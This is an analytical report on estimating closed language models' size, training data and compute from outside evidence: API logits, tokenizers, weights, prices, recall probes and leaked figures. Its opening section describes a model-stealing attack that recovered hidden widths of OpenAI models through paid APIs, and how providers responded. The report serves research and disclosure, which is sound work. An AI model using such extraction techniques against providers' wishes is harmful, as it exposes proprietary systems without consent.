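An outsider who knows the ladder still needs one dimension of the closed model. In March 2024 two research teams showed that they could get the width through companies' paid APIs. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) reported widths of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. The team also recovered the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI confirmed that all five were correct but asked the team not to publish the gpt-3.5-turbo figures.

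Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently measured the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. Their raw result was between 4,600 and 4,650, but they estimated the true width at 4,096. They reasoned that developers traditionally choose powers of two and that faulty responses could only have made the result too high. The first reason is weak for OpenAI, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and the gpt-oss models have a width of 2,880, neither of which is a power of two. The raw result may have been more accurate.

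The team then estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo had about 7 billion active parameters, because most known models with a width of 4,096 are about that size. They warned that the total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts. Microsoft's ladder gives an idea of how much higher. Its rule gives 48 layers for a width of 4,096, and adding up the blocks gives about 9 billion active parameters and 237 billion in total. The active estimate would therefore have been reasonable even for a model of this very different design, but 7 billion would have understated the total by a factor of 34.

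Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. A provider can also disguise a model's width. The team showed how to make a small GPT-2 model with a width of 768 appear to have a width of 1,024, so a width recovered from a provider that knows about the attack may be wrong. Theoretical work has continued, for example in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026).

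The attack reaches only the last layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it further. Finlayson and colleagues argued that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model. That is probably right for the width alone, but if the company also publishes a full scaling ladder, the width and the ladder together give the depth and both parameter counts.

### What tokenizers reveal about data

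The tokenizer is the only part of a release that gives direct evidence of what text the developer chose. Many closed models also have public tokenizers, because customers pay by the token and want to estimate their bills. Most developers build them with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair in a sample of text. The tokenizer lists these merges in order. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break, which suggests that the sample contained a lot of computer code.

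Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned this idea into a calculation. They collected sample text for each category, such as French or Python, and counted how often each pair occurred there after all the earlier merges. If category i made up a share αᵢ of the original text and cᵢ is the pair's count in that category's sample, then at every step

Σ αᵢ cᵢ(merged pair) ≥ Σ αᵢ cᵢ(any other pair)

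Thousands of merges give very many of these inequalities. Because the samples are not the developer's text, no set of shares satisfies every inequality, so the method finds the set that violates them least.

To test the method, the team trained 100 tokenizers for each type of mixture, on 10 gigabytes of text with known shares. Converted from the paper's squared errors, the typical error with five categories was about 0.02 percentage points for human languages and 0.06 for programming languages. It was 1.3 points for five types of English source, such as books and web pages, because these share most of their vocabulary. Random guesses were off by about 20 points. The method needs samples similar to the training text. In a test with ten languages, using Wikipedia samples for tokenizers trained on web text raised the error from about 0.015 points to 1.7.

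For commercial tokenizers, the method estimated that GPT-3.5's text was 62.6% code and only 3.2% non-English, while GPT-4o's was 39.0% non-English. These are estimates of the text used to build the tokenizer, and a developer may train the model on something else. Meta's first LLaMA model is a case where outsiders can compare the two, because Meta published the model's data mixture:

| Source | Share of the model's training data, according to Meta | Share of the tokenizer's text, as estimated |
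|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 82% | 11.3% |
| Books | 4.5% | 23.1% |

Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta built the tokenizer from a different collection of mostly books. An outsider who relied on the tokenizer would have overestimated the share of books in the model's training data by a factor of five.

Developers also borrow tokenizers. Llama 3 uses GPT-3.5's first 100,000 merges and adds 27,744 of its own, so most of its merge list reflects the text OpenAI used. The added merges came from text that was about 48% non-English, while Meta said that just over 5% of the model's training data was non-English. MAI-Base-1 uses the GPT-4o tokenizer without new merges. Microsoft had seen somewhat better results with its own tokenizers but chose OpenAI's because Microsoft's tools already worked with it. The method would therefore suggest that 39% of MAI-Base-1's data was non-English, but the multilingual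 category supplied less than 2% of its pre-training tokens.

### What weights reveal about data

The parameters also contain some information about the training text. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tried to find public text that could replace a developer's private fine-tuning data. Their method needs both the original model and the fine-tuned one. The difference between the two sets of parameters shows the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model. The method searches a public collection for texts that together would push the original model in the same direction, and uses the fine-tuned model to label them.

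In the main tests, the team fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters on 10,000 examples of a sorting task. They then selected 1,000 texts from 10,000 Wikipedia passages, retrained the original model on them and measured how often it sorted new examples correctly.

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Developer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news into 4 topics | 66% | 80% | 88% |
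| Sorting encyclopedia text into 14 classes | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Judging film reviews as positive or negative | 55% | 64% | 81% |

Selection closed about two-thirds of the gap on the news task and one-third on the film reviews, where random guessing would score 50%. The team also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models to predict ordinary text. For the model with 3 billion parameters, the selected texts reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the real data. But the method did not recover the original data. The selected texts were no more similar to it than random texts were, and both shared about 85% of its vocabulary.

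This result falls far short of recovering a pre-training dataset. The whole fine-tuning set had at most 640,000 tokens, with no more than 64 per example, while MAI-Base-1's pre-training used about 47 million times as many. Pre-training also starts from random parameters, which outsiders would need as their "before" model. The researchers also assumed that the outsider knew the fine-tuning method and the number of steps. Their approach fits a pair such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1 better, since DeepSeek released both models, but they did not test it on that pair. It would not work on gpt-oss, because OpenAI released only the finished reasoning models.

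### What gpt-oss, Gemma and Grok show about closed models

OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss with an extended version of the tokenizer used for GPT-4o and o4-mini, and reused GPT-4o's filters to remove hazardous biological and chemical material from the data. Together with the o3-style reinforcement learning, these connections make gpt-oss fair evidence of OpenAI's methods in 2025.

The two open models are much weaker evidence of the size of OpenAI's closed models. The 4-bit format lets the larger open model fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one run on systems with 16. These limits suit people who run the models themselves, but OpenAI can spread a closed model over as many chips as it likes, so it has no reason to keep the same dimensions. The two open models also don't provide a reliable rule for scaling up, because they have the same width and so can't show how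 depth and width grow together.

OpenAI also reports that gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini on its main tests. This shows that a model with 5.1 billion active parameters can perform at about that level, which makes gpt-oss a useful yardstick for closed models. But o4-mini could be several times larger and less efficient, or it could be smaller.

The evidence about Google's models is thinner. According to Hayase and colleagues, Gemma, Google's open-weight family, uses a subset of the tokenizer for Gemini, its closed family. They think Google probably made the subset by cutting off the end of the merge list. If so, their estimate of the training data for Gemma's tokenizer, 45.7% English and 28.4% other languages, also applies to Gemini's tokenizer. But the LLaMA comparison shows how far such an estimate can be from a model's actual training data, and researchers can't infer Gemini's layers,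 experts or token count from a shared tokenizer.

Developers copy one another, so a similar architecture is weak evidence that two models belong to the same family. Microsoft adopted Gemma 3's pattern of five short-range attention layers to one long-range layer, and Nvidia's method of compressing tokens before they reach the experts. An outsider who found Gemma's attention pattern in a closed Google model could not be sure that the rest of the design matched. A competitor, though, may gain more from copying a published design than from using it to guess at a hidden one.

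xAI's releases involve an older model and a larger successor. Tweakers' *xAI brengt AI-model Grok 3 uit voor betalende abonnees*, a Dutch news report, describes the company's promise to release Grok 2 once Grok 3 was running reliably, and xAI later published the weights. They give Grok 2's dimensions exactly. But even an outsider who accepts xAI's claim of a tenfold increase in compute has to guess how the company divided it:

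| What xAI kept the same | Active parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per active parameter | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| Training tokens | 10× | 1× |
| Active parameters | 1× | 10× |

If xAI had kept the tokens-per-parameter ratio and scaled the model by a rule like Microsoft's, Grok 3 would be only about one and a half times as wide and as deep as Grok 2. We cannot tell from Grok 2's weights whether xAI did either, but they are more useful for checking outside estimates of Grok 2 itself.

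## Estimating closed models from their services and from leaks

Grok 2 has public weights, but for the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, outsiders usually have no weights, parameter count or token total. They can only buy access to the service, measure what it returns, and collect what employees and analysts disclose. The service provides several signals, each of which depends on an assumption that outsiders can rarely check.

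| Signal | What it estimates | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Generation speed | Parameters read from memory at each step | The outsider knows the chips, the number format and how many users share them |
| Price | Active parameters | The outsider knows the profit margin and the utilization |
| Recall of obscure facts | Total parameters | Developers train on similar text, and the model answers when it knows |
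| Recall of popular texts | A minimum for total parameters | Every developer trained on these texts, and size matters more than other differences |
| Benchmark scores | Training compute | The developer trained as efficiently as others did |

### Speed and price

To generate a token, a chip has to read parameters from its memory, and this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The speed each user sees therefore has a ceiling:

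tokens per second ≤ chips × memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per step

Generation speed constrains estimates of a model's size only loosely, as gpt-oss-120b illustrates. If a chip serves one user, it reads 3.6 billion expert parameters at 4.25 bits each and 1.5 billion others at 16 bits each for every token, or about 5 billion bytes. An H100 reads about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, which limits it to 670 tokens per second. But a commercial service handles many users at once, and their tokens go to different experts. Each step then reads nearly the whole model, about 64 billion bytes, which limits each user to 52 tokens per second. An outsider who doesn't know how many users share the chip could misjudge the model's size by a factor of 13.

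Spreading the model over eight chips can raise the ceiling up to eightfold. Many services also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in one step. Reading the parameters once can then produce more than one token, so the ceiling no longer holds.

Price gives an estimate of active parameters, because generating a token takes about two operations for each of them:

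active parameters ≈ chip cost per token × peak speed × utilization × 3,600 ÷ (2 × price per chip-hour)

Suppose a company charges $10 per million tokens and spends all of it on H100s. Denain and Wu's ranges are $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and 1 to 20% utilization for reinforcement learning, which is largely text generation. With these ranges, the formula gives 59 billion to 2.4 trillion active parameters. If only a fifth of the price pays for chips, the lower end drops to 12 billion.

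Comparing models works better than estimating one in isolation. Several companies often sell access to the same open-weight model, and because they compete, their prices show roughly what a model of known size costs to run. Two models from one company may also have similar margins and run on similar chips, so these unknowns would cancel in the ratio of the two models' prices.

### Recall of obscure facts

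A model can work out the answer to an algebra problem, but to give the year a minor museum opened, it must have stored that year in its parameters, which have limited room. In April 2026 Bojie Li, chief scientist at the startup Pine AI, used this limit to estimate the sizes of closed models with a test called Incompressible Knowledge Probes. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026), which reproduced the work, notes that published estimates of this storage capacity range from 1.4 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Because these estimates vary, Li compared each closed model's score with those of models whose sizes are public instead of counting facts directly.

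The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. An easy one asks for the capital of Norway, and a harder one asks when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded. Li set the levels with six reference models of increasing size. A question belongs to the third level, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. No reference model could answer the questions in the seventh level. A model's accuracy A is the average of its scores on the seven levels.

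In the revised version, Li fitted a line to 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. With N as the total parameter count in billions,

A = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀ N

The line accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910). To test it, Li removed each model in turn, refitted the line and predicted the removed model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% interval was a factor of 3.2 in either direction. Some errors were much larger. The prediction was 18 billion parameters for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, and about 490 billion for Nvidia's Nemotron, which has 70 billion.

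GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Subtracting 0.242 from 0.826 and dividing by 0.159 gives 3.67, and 10 to that power is about 4,700 billion, so the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval of 1.5 to 15 trillion. Only a few of the open models used to fit the line have a trillion parameters or more, so the real uncertainty is larger than this interval.

For mixture-of-experts models, accuracy followed total parameters more closely than active parameters, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This makes sense if the model stores facts across all its experts. Sturb and LawrenceC caution that part of the gap arises because the open models have similar active parameter counts, which makes any relationship harder to see. In the first version of the paper, the typical error of predictions from active parameters was only about 13% larger than that of predictions from total parameters.

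Newer open models were no more accurate on obscure facts than older ones of the same size, and Sturb and LawrenceC confirmed this under every variation they tried. A line fitted to last year's open models should therefore still apply to this year's closed ones. That could change if developers stop training on obscure material because customers don't pay for it, and the line would then underestimate the size of new models.

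Refusals are a bigger problem. Given the line's slope, each percentage point of accuracy changes the estimated size by 16%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%, which would make the newer model 22 times smaller. But the newer model declined to answer 85% of the fifth-level questions, compared with 15% for the older one. The estimate for Claude Opus fell from 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8, which also refused more often. Estimates for models that refuse often are better read as minimums.

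Wrong answers can also help show whether two models share a base model. Models trained separately rarely give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, while versions of one model often do. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave matching answers on 56% of the questions that both got wrong. Consecutive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 matched on less than 10%, which suggests that OpenAI retrained or greatly changed the underlying model each time. Some of these comparisons rest on only about a dozen questions. Versions that share a base model also share its pre-training, so an estimate of a company's total training compute should count that pre-training only once.

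### How the estimates changed

Li's first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread widely online. Sturb and LawrenceC found two faults behind it. First, Li deducted a point for each wrong answer, but his code raised any negative score for a level to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This mostly raised the scores of small models, which guess more on hard questions. It flattened the line relating score to model size, so a high score corresponded to a much larger model. Second, at least 131 questions were ambiguous or had incorrect reference answers, often because two researchers or places had the same name.

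| Version | Estimate for GPT-5.5 | 90% interval | R² on open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's first version | 9.7 trillion | 3.2–29 trillion | 0.917 |
| Sturb and LawrenceC's correction | 1.5 trillion | 0.26–8.3 trillion | 0.815 |
| Li's revision | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15 trillion | 0.910 |

Sturb and LawrenceC took the drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to choices nobody can settle in advance. They did not present 1.5 trillion as the right answer. Li, who had produced the paper in about four days with AI agents and without outside review, agreed in a reply to their post. He listed other reasonable settings that put GPT-5.5 anywhere from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and concluded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

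His revision leaves out 89 faulty questions and drops the penalty for wrong answers, which removes the question of what to do with negative scores. The estimate is still sensitive to the penalty, however. On the revised question set, GPT-5.5 comes out between 1.0 and 4.9 trillion depending on the penalty used. Several of these settings fit the open models about equally well, so an outsider can't use the fit to choose one for a closed model that lies beyond most of the data.

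### Recall of popular texts

A month later, *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) took the opposite approach and tested models on texts that every developer has probably trained on, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. The method assumes that models have seen these texts about equally often, and that how well a model remembers them depends more on its size than on any other difference between developers.

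Nikolić took fragments of 4 to 24 tokens from random places in each of 37 popular texts and asked the model for the next word. He tried each fragment with five instructions and counted a success if any of them produced the right word. He also measured accuracy on four obscure recent works, to subtract the model's general skill at guessing words. Testing one model took about 123,000 requests and gave 444 accuracy figures.

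A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then reduced these figures to the single number z that best separated the models. For 19 dense open-weight models,

parameters in billions ≈ 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

This fit had an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the real size. The test is a little easier than it looks, because some of the models are closely related. For example, the two largest are both versions of Llama 3.1 405B, so the fit still includes one when the other is left out.

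Nikolić also compared models in pairs. If one model did better than the other on more of the texts, by a margin too large to put down to chance, he concluded that it was the bigger model. About 90% of these conclusions were correct for the dense models.

Mixtures of experts score lower than dense models of the same total size, so Nikolić claims only a minimum size for them and for closed models of unknown design. This minimum is half the size that the formula gives or the size of the largest dense model that the model beats in the pairwise test, whichever is greater. The table shows some results for open mixtures of experts.

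| Model | Total parameters listed by Nikolić | Estimated minimum | Minimum as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 670 billion | 405 billion | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 billion | 405 billion | 40% |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 222 billion | 30% |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 1,000 billion | 111 billion | 11% |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 176 billion | 151 billion | 86% |

Nikolić reports that the minimum was valid for all 16 models he tested, but the last row is doubtful. Its 176 billion comes from multiplying 8 experts by 22 billion. Mistral, which built the underlying model, gives a total of 141 billion, which is lower because the experts share some parameters. The minimum of 151 billion is therefore about 7% too high, and the formula's estimate before halving, 302 billion, is more than twice the real size. Taking the greater of two minimums also makes an overestimate more likely, because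 the result is too high if either one is.

Among closed models, the minimum size was 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 217 billion for GPT-5.3, 111 billion for GPT-5.4 and 9 billion for GPT-3.5-turbo. The GPT-3.5-turbo figure is close to the 7 billion active parameters that Finlayson and colleagues guessed from the model's width. Several models received exactly 405 billion, the size of the largest dense model available for comparison, so those results show the limit of the pairwise test. MiMo-V2-Pro has nine times as many parameters as its minimum of 111 billion, so the same minimum for GPT-5.4 doesn't mean that it is smaller than GPT-5.3.

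The two recall methods rarely contradict each other, mainly because their estimates are so loose. For GPT-4.1, Li's revision gives 0.7 to 6.9 trillion parameters, and Nikolić gives at least 111 billion. If a developer trained a model not to reproduce books, for copyright reasons, the second method would make the model look smaller than it is.

### Compute from benchmark scores

Benchmark scores can be used to estimate a model's training compute without first estimating its size. Epoch AI collects the scores of models whose compute is known and, for each benchmark, fits a curve relating score to compute. The curve is S-shaped because scores start near the level of guessing, rise, and then approach 100%. Epoch AI then uses the curve to estimate a closed model's compute from its score. It combines the results from many benchmarks, checks that they hold when some scores are left out, and adds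 what it knows about the developer's chips.

The shape of the curve determines which benchmarks are useful. If a score s, as a fraction, follows a simple S-curve in the logarithm of compute, a small error in the score changes the logarithm in proportion to

1 ÷ (s × (1 − s))

This equals 4 at a score of 50% and 21 at 95%, so a one-point error matters about five times as much at the higher score. Older benchmarks on which every leading model scores above 90% are of little use for estimating the compute behind any of those models.

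Using compute to explain scores also assumes that the closed developer trained about as efficiently as the others. Epoch AI tries to ensure this by limiting the comparison to similar models. It compared the leading models of 2024 only with models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. The comparison goes out of date quickly. Li found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about two points a month for models of the same size. Someone who used year-old models for the curve would wrongly attribute gains from better methods to more compute.

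### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, had probably taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released that February. GPT-5 did better on most benchmarks, so a compute estimate based on a benchmark curve would probably rank the two models in the wrong order. In Epoch AI's view, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning on a smaller model could improve results with less compute than another very large pre-training run. Scaling up reinforcement learning also takes new training problems and many experiments, and OpenAI had not had time to expand it enough to bring GPT-5's total compute up to GPT-4.5's.

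The argument depends on GPT-5's size relative to GPT-4.5. Suppose GPT-5 had a fifth of GPT-4.5's active parameters and trained on twice as many tokens. Its pre-training would use 40% as much compute. To make up the difference, OpenAI would have to use one and a half times as much compute on post-training as it used on pre-training GPT-5. If GPT-5 instead had half of GPT-4.5's active parameters, with the same number of tokens as before, the two pre-training runs would use equal compute, and any extra reinforcement learning would reverse the conclusion.

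Prices support the claim that GPT-5 is much smaller than GPT-4.5. OpenAI initially charged $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5 and $10 for GPT-5. If the margin and utilization were the same, GPT-5 would have a fifteenth of the active parameters. They probably differed, since a company short of chips may set a high price to discourage use. Li's test offers weaker support, with GPT-5 scoring slightly below GPT-4.1, an earlier and cheaper model, so OpenAI does not seem to have increased the total size much. Neither prices nor Li's test measures the reinforcement learning, which matters most to the comparison and is the hardest part to infer from a service.

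### GPT-4 and second-hand reports

OpenAI declined to publish the size, data or training compute of GPT-4 when it released the model in March 2023. The figures that people usually quote come from a report that SemiAnalysis published that July, based on unnamed sources:

| Quantity | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | About 1.8 trillion |
| Experts per layer | 16, of which 2 are active |
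| Active parameters | About 280 billion |
| Training tokens, counting repeats | About 13 trillion |
| Chips | About 25,000 A100s |
| Length of the run | 90 to 100 days |
| Utilization | 32 to 36% |

The two accounting identities give almost the same compute:

1. Counting operations, 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. An A100 peaks at 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit format. Over 95 days, 25,000 of them could perform 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 34% of that is 2.2 × 10²⁵.

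This match may not confirm the token count, because all the figures come from one report. If SemiAnalysis or its source calculated the 32 to 36% from that count, the two results would match even if the count were wrong.

The check is much weaker without the reported utilization. Any utilization from 10 to 60% would be believable for a run of this kind, and with 280 billion active parameters that range allows 3.8 to 23 trillion tokens. The check would catch a careless invention, such as a token count ten times too high, but not an ordinary mistake or a consistent set of false numbers.

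A second report that agrees with the first doesn't necessarily add much evidence, because both may come from the same rumour. In June 2023 the programmer George Hotz said in a podcast interview that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. SemiAnalysis described 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, or about 1.78 trillion not counting shared parameters. The totals are close even though the designs differ. Perhaps two people with real knowledge described the same model differently, or perhaps a single total had been circulating and people filled in the details.

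Evidence from a separate source is more useful, even when it is vague. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. The reported chip count and training time give 57 million chip-hours, so the run alone would have cost $100 million at $1.75 per chip-hour. That price is plausible, although Altman didn't say what the cost included.

Li's test provides another check because it uses the model's answers rather than anyone's account of the model. GPT-4 scored 68.6%, which corresponds to 620 billion parameters, with an interval of 200 billion to 2 trillion. The reported 1.8 trillion is near the top of that interval. But a reported 300 billion would also have fallen within it, and the test doesn't check the reported tokens, chips or days. The close match between the two identities does not justify narrowing the factor-of-31 uncertainty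 that Epoch AI attaches to GPT-4's compute.

### Adding a size estimate to a budget

A size estimate becomes more useful when an outsider also knows something about the developer's chips or spending. Denain and Wu report that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. Suppose an outsider wants to know how many tokens a developer used to train a closed model. Training the model cost that whole $500 million, and its recall of obscure facts suggests it has 2 trillion parameters.

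An outsider can estimate compute by dividing the money spent on training by the price of a chip-hour, then multiplying by the speed the chips sustained. The size estimate is for total parameters, so the outsider also has to guess what share is active for each token. Recent open models and the reports about GPT-4 suggest 3 to 16%.

| Input | Range | Factor either way |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 0.6–6.4 trillion | 3.2 |
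| Active share | 3–16% | 2.3 |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50–3 | 1.4 |
| Utilization | 15–35% | 1.5 |

Combining independent errors on a logarithmic scale, as before, gives these results:

| Result | Central estimate | Range | Factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.1–3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.7 |
| Active parameters | 140 billion | 33–580 billion | 4.2 |
| Training tokens | 230 trillion | 50–1,070 trillion | 4.6 |
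| Tokens per active parameter | 1,700 | 90–31,000 | 18 |

The compute estimate is fairly good because it doesn't depend on the model's size. The estimate of tokens per parameter is the worst because it divides by the size twice. Its range includes every mixture of experts in the earlier table of recent models, so an outsider would have learned as much by assuming that this developer does what the others do. Adding Nikolić's minimum would not help, because even 405 billion is below the range that the first method gives.

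The token estimate does show that something is wrong with the starting assumption. Even 50 trillion tokens is more than any developer in that table reported using. With 140 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, pre-training would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 13% of the compute that $500 million could buy. The simpler explanation is that the $500 million did not all go to pre-training one model, and Denain and Wu's total does cover several models and their post-training. Another possibility is that the model activates far more parameters than open models do.

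The same method works for a cluster figure, using the number of chips and days instead of the money and the hourly price. In either case, the model's size contributes the most uncertainty. If the developer published the active parameter count, the uncertainty in the token estimate would shrink from a factor of 4.6 to a factor of 1.7.

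## Testing reconstructions on models whose figures are known

Since outsiders can't check a token estimate for a closed model, they can test the method that produced it on a model whose developer has published nearly everything. They hide one figure, derive it from the others and compare the result with the published value. They should write down the utilization they assume before looking at the hidden figure, because some plausible utilization will fit almost any total. The hidden figure also must not be one the developer calculated from the other published figures, because recovering it would only repeat that calculation.

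### Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, is a good test case because it is dense, so its active and total parameter counts are the same. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives its dimensions, token count, compute and utilization. The chip-hours come from Meta's model card, reproduced in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. Each reconstruction in the table estimates one figure as if it were unknown. The last two rows assume 40% utilization, the middle of Epoch AI's usual range.

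| Hidden figure | Derived from | Result | Published | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Layer dimensions | 405.8 billion | 405 billion | +0.2% |
| Compute | Parameters and tokens | 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | −0.2% |
| Tokens | Batch sizes and learning-rate schedule | 17.3 trillion | 15.6 trillion | +11% |
| Chip-hours | Compute and assumed utilization | 26.6 million | 30.84 million | −14% |
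| Tokens | Chip-hours, parameters and assumed utilization | 18.1 trillion | 15.6 trillion | +16% |

The close match on compute is weak evidence, because Meta almost certainly calculated its figure with the same factor-of-six rule. Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for each passage of 8,192 tokens in its benchmarking instructions for the same model. That is 9% more than the rule gives and would put the whole run at 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Attention explains nearly all of the difference if Nvidia assumes that every token is compared with all 8,192 in the passage. If each token is compared only with earlier ones, attention adds about 4% to the rule's figure.

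The figures for Meta's first LLaMA family have a similar problem. Meta reported that its 65-billion-parameter model trained at 380 tokens per second on each of 2,048 A100 chips, and that 1.4 trillion tokens would take about 21 days. Dividing the tokens by the total speed gives 20.8 days, but Meta had derived its 21 days from the same speed, so the match doesn't confirm how long the run lasted. The speed is still useful for calculating utilization. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates 49.46% from it, while the factor-of-six rule gives 47.5%.

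The learning-rate schedule is a better test because Meta set it separately from the token count. The schedule covers 1.2 million updates. Each update used about 8.4 million tokens until the run had processed 2.87 trillion, and about 16.8 million after that, so the full schedule would use 17.3 trillion tokens, 11% more than the reported count. Meta may have stopped before the end of the schedule. It also trained on about 800 billion tokens of longer passages, and adding those to the reported count would reduce the error to 5%.

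### Why the chip-hours imply only 35% utilization

In 30.84 million hours, H100s can perform at most 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit format. Meta's 3.8 × 10²⁵ is 35% of that. But Meta reports 43% utilization on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips and 38% in the long-passage stage. Several things could explain the gap:

- Meta kept the run productive for just over 90% of the elapsed time. If the chip-hours include the lost time, utilization while training was about 38%.
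- Adding attention raises this to between 40 and 42%, depending on which of the two counts is right.
- Meta describes the long-passage stage as following the 15.6 trillion tokens. If its 800 billion tokens are extra, they add at least 5% to the operations.
- The hours may include post-training. In each of six rounds, Meta had the model generate typically 10 to 30 answers per prompt and kept the best, and generating text uses chips inefficiently.

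The first two are enough to bring the result into Meta's range. The published totals don't show how much each one contributed.

The model card also lists 7.0 million chip-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1.46 million for the 8-billion-parameter one. Meta reports a training dataset of about 15 trillion tokens for the family. If the smaller models also trained on about that many tokens, they provide two more tests.

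| Model | Implied utilization | Tokens derived at 30–50% utilization | Error at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405B | 35% | 13.6–22.6 trillion | 1.2× too high |
| 70B | 25% | 17.8–29.7 trillion | 1.6× too high |
| 8B | 14% | 32–54 trillion | 2.9× too high |

The usual range contains the right answer only for the largest model. Attention adds about 13% to the operations of the 8B model, far too little to explain its result. Post-training and tests may make up a larger share of a small model's hours, and Meta had less reason to optimise a run that cost a twentieth as much as the largest model's.

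An outsider should therefore use the utilization of a similarly sized model where possible. With 5.1 billion active parameters, gpt-oss-120b is closer in size to the 8B model than to the 405B one. At 14% utilization, its 2.1 million chip-hours would have been enough to train on about 34 trillion tokens, compared with 97 trillion at 40%. The comparison is imperfect because gpt-oss-120b also has to move tokens between experts.

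### Mistaking 54 days for the whole run

Meta reported 466 interruptions to training during a "54-day snapshot period". A reader who hadn't seen the model card could easily mistake this period for the whole run. A 54-day run on 16,384 chips would use 21.2 million chip-hours, which would mean 50% utilization.

A utilization of 50% is physically possible. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on removing dangerous knowledge from training data, reports 56% on 128 H100s and cites a practical limit of about 80% of the advertised peak for matrix multiplication on that chip. But 50% is higher than any utilization Meta reported for this model, and allowing for interruptions and attention would raise it to about 58%. The published chip-hours rule out 50%, since they would keep 16,384 chips busy for 78 days. The run lasted even longer if Meta used 8,192 chips for part of it.

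A news article by Notebookcheck made this mistake and two others. It gave 54 days as the time spent on pre-training, attributed 39.3 million chip-hours to the 405B model although that total covers all three models, and gave the training data as 16.55 trillion tokens, which is the amount Meta's scaling law recommended rather than the amount Meta used. These figures conflict with others in the article. Fitting 39.3 million chip-hours into 54 days would take about 30,300 chips, nearly twice the 16,384 that the article reports. Training 405 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens would take 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of the stated 3.8 × 10²⁵.

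### Estimates made before the answer was public

Hiding a known figure is an imperfect test because the person estimating it may already know the answer. A published estimate that the developer later confirms or refutes is stronger evidence, but there are few of these.

Alan D. Thompson, an analyst who publishes estimates of model sizes, estimated on his page *Grok* that Grok 2 had about 600 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. He apparently did so before the weights came out. xAI released the weights in 2025, as The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reported. xAI's model page, *Grok 2*, lists 269.5 billion parameters, so Thompson's parameter estimate was about 2.2 times the actual figure.

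People's first guesses varied even with the files available. The user amgadhasan asked about the model's design in *What do we know about the architecture so far?* on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights. The table compares the replies with a later count from the files.

| Basis of the guess | Guess | Counted from the weights | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size | 250 billion total | 269.5 billion | 7% too low |
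| "Rough calculations" | 260 billion total | 269.5 billion | 4% too low |
| "Rough calculations" | 30 billion active | 115 billion | 3.8× too low |
| Similarity to Grok-1 | 314 billion total | 269.5 billion | 17% too high |

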